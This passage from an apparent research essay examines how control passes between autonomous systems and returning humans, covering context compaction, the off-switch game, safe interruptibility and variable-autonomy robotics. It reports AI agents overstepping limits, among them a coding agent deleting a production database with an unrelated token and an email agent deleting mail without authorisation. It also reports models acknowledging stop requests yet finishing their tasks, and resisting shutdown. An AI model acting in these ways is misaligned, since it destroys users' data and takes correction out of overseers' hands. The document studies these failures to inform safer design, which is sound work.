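A crew may resist outside direction because it knows more than the people giving it. Supolkina and colleagues favour a similar explanation for Mars-500, where the crew found they could solve problems themselves without harming the mission's protocol. If knowledge is the reason, a crew should object mainly when it has information that mission control lacks, and less once both have the same data. Researchers could test this by giving mission control full data for some decisions and partial data for others, then having independent experts judge how often the crew's objections were right.

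Another possibility is that the crew has formed its own norms. The SIRIUS-19 crew members began to communicate more alike and to describe one another as more similar to themselves. They also became more cohesive at work, though less so in their leisure time. Heinicke, Dunn and colleagues note in *Evolution of Crew Work Routines in Autonomous, Long-Duration Mars Simulation Missions* (2017) that HI-SEAS crews typically organise their own schedules around assigned tasks. Such routines could make a crew resist even a harmless instruction, like one to swap two chores whose order doesn't matter. If so, a newcomer who has the same technical information but none of the habits should accept the instruction more easily than the others do.

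Or the crew may resent losing status. None of these studies measured that directly. Goemaere and colleagues come nearest, but feeling pressured by the ground team isn't the same as losing rank. Those who had been leading would presumably have the most to lose, and they are not always easy to identify. In *Leading the Crew to Mars*, Lungeanu, DeChurch and colleagues (2025) studied 13 HERA crews and found that the commander was the most likely to be seen as a leader but often shared that position. Five of the crews went through a period with no single recognised leader.

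If status is the reason, former leaders should resist most, even when an order matches what they had already planned. The best test would compare crews that gained authority and then lost it with crews that never had it, after equal time in the habitat and with equal access to information. It would need many crews, because people who live together influence one another. The 16 participants in the HERA campaign belonged to only four crews, and each of the other missions in the table had one.

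### How far the comparison with machines goes

Like an isolated crew, software that has run a habitat for months has better local information than the people giving it orders. It may have good grounds to object to a newcomer's order, so the newcomer needs a way to see the data behind the objection. Unlike mission control, however, people who arrive can inspect the habitat themselves. The software's advantage should therefore shrink quickly for anything they can see and last longer for decisions it made before they came.

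Software can also leave changes unreported, although for different reasons than a crew. People may report less because they need less help, or because they are tired or withdrawn. Software mostly records what its designers set it to record, so they can require it to log each change with the reason, as Badger wants for a ship at Mars. People who return should not take a log with few entries as proof that little has changed, just as mission control should not assume that a crew that reports little is doing well.

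A software agent can also accumulate plans, settings and past choices that shape its later work, much as a crew's routines do. These can keep it working as it did before, even if it has no loyalty to a group.

The studies of crews offer no evidence that an AI resents losing authority, so nobody should assume that it does. If an AI carries on after a person has overruled it, engineers should first check whether the command reached it, what other instructions it had and how its developers trained it. A more considerate tone might calm an irritated crew but may make no difference to an AI. Explaining the reason for an order could help with both, because a crew may follow the order more willingly and an AI may be able to apply the reason to cases the order didn't mention.

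## Why a software agent may carry on as if it were alone

When an AI agent keeps to its old course after its user returns, the cause may be the program around the language model. The model only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program that turns this text into actions. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tools called in the reply and sends back the results. It repeats these steps until the work is done or something else ends the loop, such as a spending cap or a person pressing Stop.

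This loop can run without a person, because a schedule or another agent can start a turn. Joshi separates watched turns, when somebody is there to answer questions, from unwatched ones. The model learns about the outside world only through the text it receives, known as the context. *Slipstream* (2026) calls the context the agent's working state, because it records what the agent has observed, which constraints apply and what remains to be done. If a user comes back and watches the screen without typing, the context may not change. An arrival affects the agent only when the harness or the user turns it into a message or a command.

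### What survives a summary

A long run exceeds the maximum size of the model's context. Most harnesses handle this by compaction. They have the model summarise the work so far, discard most of the conversation and continue from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. *RECAP* (2026) instructs its model to write a "handoff summary for another agent", so each compaction is a small handover. A long run can contain many of these before any person takes over. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 15 to 28 per run for two OpenAI models with the size limit set low.

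Agents keep to their original goal well over long runs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and about a thousand calls to the model, and none drifted from the goal. On large tasks, one model's adherence to its own first plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the run, but nearly all the unplanned work still contributed to the game. The few real violations concerned how the agent was supposed to work, such as starting to code when the user had asked only for a plan.

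Summaries often lose the same kind of instruction. Salle and colleagues checked whether 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading the half-finished program, but an instruction not to touch the billing code may exist only in the conversation.

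Each summary builds on the last, so omissions add up. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or deriving their version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents had explicit instructions from the harness to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first summary.

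An experiment with an email inbox gives better evidence that a lost instruction changes behaviour. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. After compaction, they sent a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The compaction summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions. By my arithmetic, the agent deleted emails in 37 percent of the sessions where the summary omitted the instruction and 8 percent of those where the summary kept it.

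A returning user could easily cause the same failure by glancing at the progress and typing "continue", assuming that yesterday's rule still holds. Repeating the rule in that message reduced the deletions, but they still happened in 13 sessions out of 100.

In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17 percent of such rules on average, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81 percent of instructions survived. The figures measure different things, and neither is a general rate for agents. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and planted a rule at the start of a very long conversation, while the 81 percent includes requirements about what to build, which survive best. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90 percent of the rules when they stored them separately and added them back after each summary. *RECAP* keeps the original request word for word, which protects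 rules stated at the start but not those a user adds later.

### Permissions, schedules and helpers

A standing permission is an approval or credential that stays valid until someone withdraws it. It usually sits in a settings file or an account, so compaction doesn't affect it. A long solo phase can therefore erase the instructions that limited an agent while leaving its permissions in place. Suppose a user lets an agent change a database for one repair and tells it to touch nothing else. A week later the repair is finished and the summary no longer includes the restriction, but the credential still works.

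Work can also continue outside the conversation the user has joined. An agent may start a second agent to do a separate job, and an instruction telling the first agent to change course may not reach the second. A job scheduled for 3 a.m. will start then unless someone changes the schedule, whatever the user and the agent agreed the previous afternoon.

Joshi therefore wants a stop to apply everywhere, so that no new tool run or model request starts after it. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, failed at least part of the test for this. Because this is one program, assessed by its builder, the result is little evidence of how common the fault is. It does suggest that the fault is easy to miss, since Crewroom failed even though Joshi had written the rule down.

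Facts in the context also go out of date. If an agent reads a file at midnight and a colleague edits it at eight, the context still holds the midnight version. Unless the harness reports the change or the agent checks the file again, the agent may carry on with a plan that made sense for the midnight version.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is meant for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

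The agent deleted the volume using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. It needed only a single command, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the command and the token but disputes other details. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account, and the steps for creating it didn't make the choice of scope obvious. Crane feared the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire,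 deletes company's entire database* that Crane later agreed the data was back.

The incident clearly involved a failure of permissions. The token allowed far more than its purpose required, and it was stored where an agent working on something else could find it. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for, but the hosting system didn't enforce that rule. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action, so the problems with the token are better established than any conclusion drawn from the "confession".

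The incident shows much less about handover. Neither account describes the agent working alone for a long time, or ignoring an order from a person who then arrived. Crane was alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The closest link to handover is that Crane had given away authority without knowing how much.

Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its dashboard already were. That gives an absent person some time to find a mistake. But this deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour limit would have expired on Sunday, before many offices reopen.

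### The off-switch game

Even an agent that receives an order clearly may have a reason not to follow it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, and it can:

- act at once, which yields *U*;
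- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding *U*, or switches the robot off, yielding 0.

If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A perfectly rational human allows good actions and blocks harmful ones. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The human's decision gives the robot information about the action, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

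If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the judge blocks the action when it would do harm.

Now suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that the action is good, and the human chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time. Acting yields 9.7. Deferring yields 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, because the expected gain lost to mistaken refusals exceeds the expected loss that correct refusals prevent. The table shows results as both percentages vary.

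| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 5% | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 5% | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 9.4 |

An agent has reason to defer to a perfect judge even when it is highly confident, and to consult a fallible one when it is unsure. It no longer has reason to defer when it is confident enough and expects enough human error. With a 5 percent error rate, this happens at about 97.4 percent confidence.

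When a person arrives partway through the work, their error rate and the agent's confidence can both make the agent less likely to defer. A newcomer knows little about the work and may make more mistakes than someone who has followed it. An agent that is 95 percent sure should defer to a person who errs 5 percent of the time, but not to one who errs 20 percent of the time. The agent may also have grown more confident while working alone simply because nobody contradicted it.

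That confidence can be wrong. Suppose the agent puts the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.8. It expects 9.7 from acting and 9.4 from deferring, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring to the same fallible human is worth 7.4. Compaction could contribute to such a mistake if "probably the test database" in one summary became "the test database" in the next, though the studies of summaries cited above didn't test for this.

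Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected that the original analysis calculated the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, and they generalised it. Neither version predicts how a language model will behave, because developers don't have to build an agent that calculates the value of its options before it acts. The game shows what can go wrong if deference depends on such a calculation.

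### Should deference be built in?

One reply is that an agent should accept correction regardless of its own estimates, and that developers should train or build this in. The numbers above partly support this. When the agent's 99 percent confidence is justified, always deferring loses about 0.3 per decision. When the true figure is 80 percent, deferring gains 3.4. So if more than about 8 percent of the agent's very confident judgments are inflated in this way, always deferring does better than letting the agent decide. An agent that has worked alone for a week has little basis for judging whether its own share is above 8 percent.

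The simplest objection to an agent that defers to everyone is that it will also defer to people who have no authority or no idea what is happening, such as a toddler. Its designers therefore have to say whose orders count. Giving an agent the right attitude to being shut down is also hard. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work tried to adjust a robot's goals so that it would allow a shutdown. At best, they say, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which left it with no reason to protect the switch.

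Instructions alone are unreliable too. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models resisted shutdown more often when Schlatter and colleagues moved the command to allow it from the user's message into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's messages. This is evidence against relying on a stronger instruction, but it doesn't show whether better training would work.

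The game also assumes that the human will answer. An agent that asks a question at midnight may get no reply until nine in the morning, and if it always waits for one, it is of little use overnight. The rules on passing authority should determine when it waits.

I think built-in deference is easiest to defend in a narrow form, where the agent always obeys a stop order from a recognised principal, a person or organisation whose instructions it is meant to follow. Waiting for approval of every action would be far more burdensome. Even stopping can do damage, for instance halfway through moving a database, so the agent may need to reach a safe state first.

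### Learning from being interrupted

Training an agent to accept interruptions creates a problem because the agent also learns from the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so its reward is 1, compared with 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, the average reward for fetching is now 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

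Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. It should not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task it learns. Their proofs also require that early interruptions sometimes fail to take effect, so that the agent can explore enough, and that the chance of an interruption taking effect rises towards certainty.

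Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will make the best available choice next. If a person forces a different choice, the estimate still uses the best one, so the interruption doesn't bias it in the long run. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the choice the agent actually makes next, even if a person forced it, so the agent learns to assign a lower value to places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong removed this effect by having Sarsa learn from the choice the agent would have made without the interruption.

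In one of their examples, an agent can come to avoid interruptions without any drive to survive. The best course is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the agent is interrupted at least half the time. A second course gives slightly less reward at each step but never leads to an interruption, and it is worth 1.8. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will choose the second course.

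The result has limits that matter for present agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this sense. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. The theory also concerns what an agent learns over many interruptions, not how it should use a correction during a single job. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) accordingly treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

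Orseau and Armstrong also mention a case much closer to a planned arrival, in which the agent knows it will be interrupted at two every morning. It should prepare its work so that stopping does little harm. They say this case may need a completely different solution.

### Corrections and stop requests during a task

Two studies from 2026 tested what agents do when a message arrives after work has begun. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a map service. About 60 percent of the way through each task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44 percent and the weakest model, Mistral Large 3, about 23 percent. Most successes came within ten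 actions of the message.

In one failed run, the user changed the starting point while the agent was comparing walking and driving times. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. To use the correction, it had to change the form and have the map recalculate. An agent may acknowledge a message like this without doing either.

The comparison runs never received the new information, so they don't show how the models would have done with the full request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard. An added requirement turned a success into a failure in only one to five of the 165 tasks per model. The tasks were also short, with at most about 30 calls to the model by default, and newer models may do better.

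A stop request is different because the agent has to leave its task unfinished. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents check the health of a server and sent a stop request after their first or second command. The request appeared in a command's output in 20 trials and as a message in the conversation in another 20. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of the 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They never acknowledged the request when it appeared in command output, and when it came as a message they always acknowledged it but still finished the task.

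Ignoring the request in the output may have been reasonable. Joshi recommends treating text returned by tools as data, because anyone might have written it, and an agent that obeyed all of it would be easy to hijack. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 20 trials with a message in the conversation.

The result also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the request in the command output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a separate test of requests not to start, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. Both GPT models were much more likely to stay out of a job than to leave one they had started, though the tasks and the wording differed. The jobs took only a few commands, so the study doesn't show what happens after hours of work. Several of the models are also old.

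Munirathinam then had a program in the harness, instead of the model, watch for the stop request and end the loop as soon as it appeared. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models and made no false stops in 60 runs without a request. When the models had to respond to the request themselves on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The design guarantees a perfect score, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure the models' willingness to stop.

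A software agent controls only the loop it is built around, so a helper or scheduled job running elsewhere can continue after that loop stops. *The Law of Stop* points out that people can also halt an agent by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Revoking a shared credential can stop every helper and scheduled job that depends on it, including ones the returning user doesn't know about, and can leave their work half done.

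## Rules for passing authority between machine and human

Stopping an agent is only part of a handover. A person who arrives may want to take over the work, redirect it or leave it running, so the system needs a rule for who can transfer control between human and machine. There are three basic arrangements.

| Who may switch control | How a change starts | What the other side should acknowledge | How it fails |
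|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human | The human presses a button or gives an order | The machine confirms the change and says which mode it is now in | The human is absent, busy or unaware that a change would help |
| Either side | The human gives an order, or the machine detects a problem and switches | Each confirms that it has registered the other's switch | The two keep taking control back from each other |
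| Both together | One side makes a proposal | The other accepts before anything changes | Nobody answers, and control stays where it was |

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared having the human switch control with having the robot switch it, while people guided a robot through a simulated office and did a second task. When the robot switched, the work was more efficient and people found it less demanding, but they had poorer situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would come next. These people had been present from the start. Someone who has just arrived knows less to begin with, so losing awareness would be a bigger problem for them.

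In mixed-initiative control, either the human or the machine may switch control from one to the other. This is useful when an operator is too busy to notice trouble or has lost contact with the robot.

Requiring both sides to agree before control changes hands prevents surprises but can leave both waiting. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of this rule. In one, the side that didn't propose the change must consent to it. In the other, the human and the software negotiate, both making concessions as time passes. Any such rule needs a default for when nobody replies, and the time to criticality limits how long the machine can wait before using it.

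A system can also combine the arrangements, so that the human can take control at any time but the machine can only offer it. This works in many cases where a human arrives, because the newcomer's authority is clear and the machine can still raise a problem. The system still needs a rule for what the machine should do when it offers the human a decision and gets no answer.

### The office assistants that cancelled meetings

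A research group at the University of Southern California faced this problem in its own offices in 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the group's system, Electric Elves, which gave each member a software assistant called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped find speakers. The hardest judgment it regularly had to make was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than the software, but might not reply when asked.

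The first version learned from its user's earlier choices when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room and no answer came. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday made the decision itself. This worked better at first, but round-the-clock use led to four memorable failures:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
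- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

Two of these failures followed directly from the time limit. After five minutes of silence, the software had no better grounds for cancelling a meeting than when it asked. The repeated delays had a different cause. Each was reasonable by itself, but the software never accounted for the nuisance they caused together.

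Scerri and colleagues replaced the agent's single choice between acting and asking with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance. Some steps give the decision to a human or to the agent, often with a time limit. Others change the circumstances to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. HDHA means that the agent asks the human, postpones the deadline (D), asks again and then decides.

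To choose between strategies, the software weighs the quality of each party's decision against the cost of waiting for it. A simplified version of the test for taking a decision back uses these quantities:

- *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected values of the human's decision and the agent's, allowing for how often each is wrong and what a mistake costs.
- *t* is the present time, and *T* is the time when the human will answer, or the deadline after which waiting costs nothing more.
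- *W*(*t*) is the total cost of leaving the decision unmade until time *t*.
- E means the average over the times when the human might answer.

The agent should take the decision back if

E[*W*(*T*)] − *W*(*t*) > *Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ

The agent compares the expected loss from further waiting with what the human's better judgement would add. Waiting that has already happened doesn't count. If losses from delay grow at a steady rate and the human is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, the comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. It should take the decision back when the losses start to grow faster or an answer becomes less likely.

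Getting more time for a person to answer is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. It helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes no difference if the person is about to reply anyway or won't reply at all.

Strategies can differ greatly in value. In the researchers' model, which used arbitrary units, a small meeting with the user in the office had a value of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited without limit, and 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once. This difference between meetings explains why no single time limit worked for all of them.

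Ten people used the assistants between June and December 2000, and the software monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures recurred after they introduced the new method. Planning was only part of the reason the repeated delays ended, because the new version also had a fixed rule against postponing any meeting four times or more. Users could also add their own rules. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask before acting in certain situations. These limits let people control how the software shared decisions without making every decision themselves.

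Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

This evidence comes from single decisions that software passed to people at work, so it only partly applies to someone returning to a long-running machine. The researchers assumed that a user who answered would answer correctly. That is reasonable when the question is whether you will be at your own meeting, but much less so when it is about a fault that developed while you were away.

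Mirsky and colleagues recommend transfer-of-control strategies for present-day AI agents. They add that an agent would have to allow for uncertainty about what its tools will do, whether it can reverse an action and whether anyone is available to answer. An agent with a question at midnight could set the affected work aside, do something else and ask again at nine in the morning.

### A worked example

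The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a machine finds a fault just as a person arrives. The machine would choose the wrong repair 10 percent of the time. The person would do so 2 percent of the time, but would first need 15 minutes to understand the fault. Each error carries a penalty of 100.

The expected loss from errors is 0.10 × 100 = 10 if the machine acts and 0.02 × 100 = 2 if the person does. Waiting 15 minutes for the person therefore reduces that loss by 8, so waiting is better only if each minute of delay adds a loss of less than 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53.

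| Choice | Cost of delay | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the person, with delay costing 0.3 a minute | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Wait for the person, with delay costing 1 a minute | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Spend 2 to slow the fault so that delay costs 0.2 a minute, then wait | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The last row shows the value of gaining time. A fault that causes a loss of 1 a minute is too harmful to leave while waiting for the person, but a temporary measure with little downside, such as closing a valve, makes it worth bringing the person in.

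Other changes to the assumptions move the limit:

- If there is only an even chance that the person will be ready after 15 minutes, and the machine decides otherwise, waiting saves 4 on average and the limit falls to about 0.27 a minute.
- If the machine really errs 20 percent of the time and has underestimated this, waiting saves 18 and the limit rises to 1.2.
- If ten of the 15 minutes have passed, only five remain to pay for. Waiting for the rest is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than 1.6 a minute.

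Deferring to a newcomer who makes too many mistakes is worse than letting the machine decide, as in the off-switch game. Here the newcomer has the right to decide from the first minute but needs 15 minutes to become the better judge.

### Putting a price on the switch

This example charges for delay and mistakes but not for the change of control itself. A model published in August 2026 includes that cost. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat the human and the machine as a team that wants to keep one shared total cost as low as possible. Only one of them is in control at any moment, and at each step the team compares the options using five quantities:

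- *V*ₕ is the expected future cost if the human has control next, and *V*ₐ is the same for the autonomous machine.
- *h* is the human's cost of taking part in a switch, such as the effort of redirecting attention.
- *a* is the machine's cost of taking part.
- *p* is the chance that the human takes over when this would be worthwhile but the machine hasn't offered control.

For short, let *S* = *V*ₐ − *V*ₕ, the amount that human control would save.

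The human has the higher rank, so the rules differ for the two sides. When the human is in control, the machine can ask for control but can't take it, and a change requires both to agree. When the machine is in control, the human can override it without its consent, although the model assumes that this happens only with probability *p*. The choices while the machine has control are then:

| Choice | Expected future cost | Better than leaving the machine in control if |
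|---|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | *V*ₐ | – |
| The human overrides | *V*ₐ − *pS* + *h* | *S* > *h* ÷ *p* |
| Both agree to hand over | *V*ₐ − *S* + *h* + *a* | *S* > *h* + *a* |

An override avoids the machine's switching cost but may not happen. It can be the best choice only if *p* is greater than *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 in Banik and Hovakimyan's test, where *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2. With an attentive human and *p* at 0.7, the machine should keep control while *S* is below about 0.43. The human should override when *S* is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handover when *S* is higher.

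With a less attentive human and *p* at 0.4, an override is never the best choice. An agreed handover has a cost of 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if human control saves more than that. Banik and Hovakimyan's printed rule would start the handover at 0.33, but their table of costs supports starting it at 0.5.

When the human is in control, the same calculation applies in reverse, and the machine should take over only if this saves more than the 0.5 penalty for switching. Small changes in performance therefore don't cause control to switch back and forth.

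Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Over 1,000 runs, its average cost (a score where lower is better) was 40.5. That was 6 percent lower than when the human always had control (43.2) and 11 percent lower than when the machine always did (45.6). A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far off target, averaged 55.3, worse than never switching.

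The "human" in this test was a second control program, with values of *p* that the researchers chose in advance. Each run averaged 1.8 switches in three simulated seconds, which no real operator could follow. The test shows that the calculation can work when its inputs are right, but not how people behave.

For an arrival, *h* would have to include the time the newcomer needs to understand the situation, and *V*ₕ would fall as the newcomer learned. The chance *p* is also hard to interpret. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating it from how often people step in, and alerting the operator if it is too low. But a person may leave a machine alone because they aren't paying attention or because the machine is doing well, and a count of interventions doesn't show which.

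### Conflict for control

In tests with real operators, a switching rule based on performance sometimes led to a conflict for control, in which human and machine repeatedly took control back from each other. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) presents the rule as part of EMICS, a program that can switch a robot between manual driving and driving itself. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. If the robot stays well below that speed and isn't reversing, EMICS gives control to the other side. The operator can also switch at any time by pressing a button.

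In the first of their two experiments, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the robot's laser scanner made its self-driving worse. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving. The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and "victims" (a toy meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one) and marked what they found on a floor plan.

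Panagopoulos and colleagues later compared EMICS with an improved version, HierEMICS. Each of the 13 participants used both programs to explore a simulated disaster site with five points of interest, and also had to compare rotated objects. The table gives averages per run.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arena, 16 people | Human only | 419 | 0.63 | 10.4 |
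| | Either side (EMICS) | 374 | 0.38 | 13.6 |
| | Software only | 392 | 0.81 | 3.1 |
| Real building, 12 people | Nobody (manual driving) | 366 | 0.25 | – |
| | Human only | 328 | 0.08 | 9.1 |
| | Either side (EMICS) | 350 | 0.08 | 15.1 |
| Simulated disaster site, 13 people | Either side (EMICS) | 283 | 1.23 | 28.2 |
| | Either side (HierEMICS) | 272 | 0.23 | 16.4 |

In the simulated arena, people finished faster with EMICS than when only they could switch control. But the same people had done the runs without EMICS seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. Collisions did not differ significantly. In the real building, letting people switch control themselves clearly beat manual driving, while EMICS did not differ significantly from either.

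Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to conflict for control between the operators and EMICS. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past a box in a narrow doorway. This stopped the robot's progress towards its recorded goal, so EMICS treated it as poor driving and switched to self-driving. The operators then switched back to finish what they were doing. Many operators said they generally trusted EMICS but sometimes found it intrusive. Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer, though this might be because struggling operators triggered more switches.

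HierEMICS adds two kinds of information about the operator. A webcam tracks the operator's head position to judge whether they are attending to the screen, and a program estimates where they are trying to go. The rules apply in a fixed order. If the operator looks away while driving, the software takes over. If the operator is attending and seems to be exploring something of interest, the software leaves control as it is, even when progress towards the old goal is poor. If neither condition holds, the original EMICS rules apply.

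With HierEMICS, the experimenters counted 4.8 conflicts per run, compared with 9.9 for EMICS. The participants, who said aloud when they felt a conflict, reported 3.9 and 9.0. Collisions also fell significantly. Ten of the 13 participants had none with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. Those who did collide mostly blamed the struggle over control. Completion time and workload did not change significantly. Panagopoulos and colleagues added both kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

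The operators in all three experiments were present from the start, so none of the experiments tested an arrival. But the cause of the conflicts should also apply when a person arrives later. People often come back to a machine because they want something different from what it is doing. If the machine judges them by the goal it had while working alone, it will mistake a change of plan for bad performance. So when a person takes control, the machine should stop judging them by the old goal until they confirm it or set a new one.

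### Mode confusion

Problems arise when the human and the machine both try to take control, or when each leaves a job to the other. Mode confusion is when a person is wrong about which mode a machine is in and therefore about what it will do.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that during the approach, the pilot selected a mode in which the automatic systems began to add power for a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed, but the pilot believed that it still did. The aircraft slowed far below its target of 137 knots, and the crew noticed too late to recover. The Board also criticised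 how the crew managed the descent and monitored the speed, and found the automatic systems complex and poorly explained in training.

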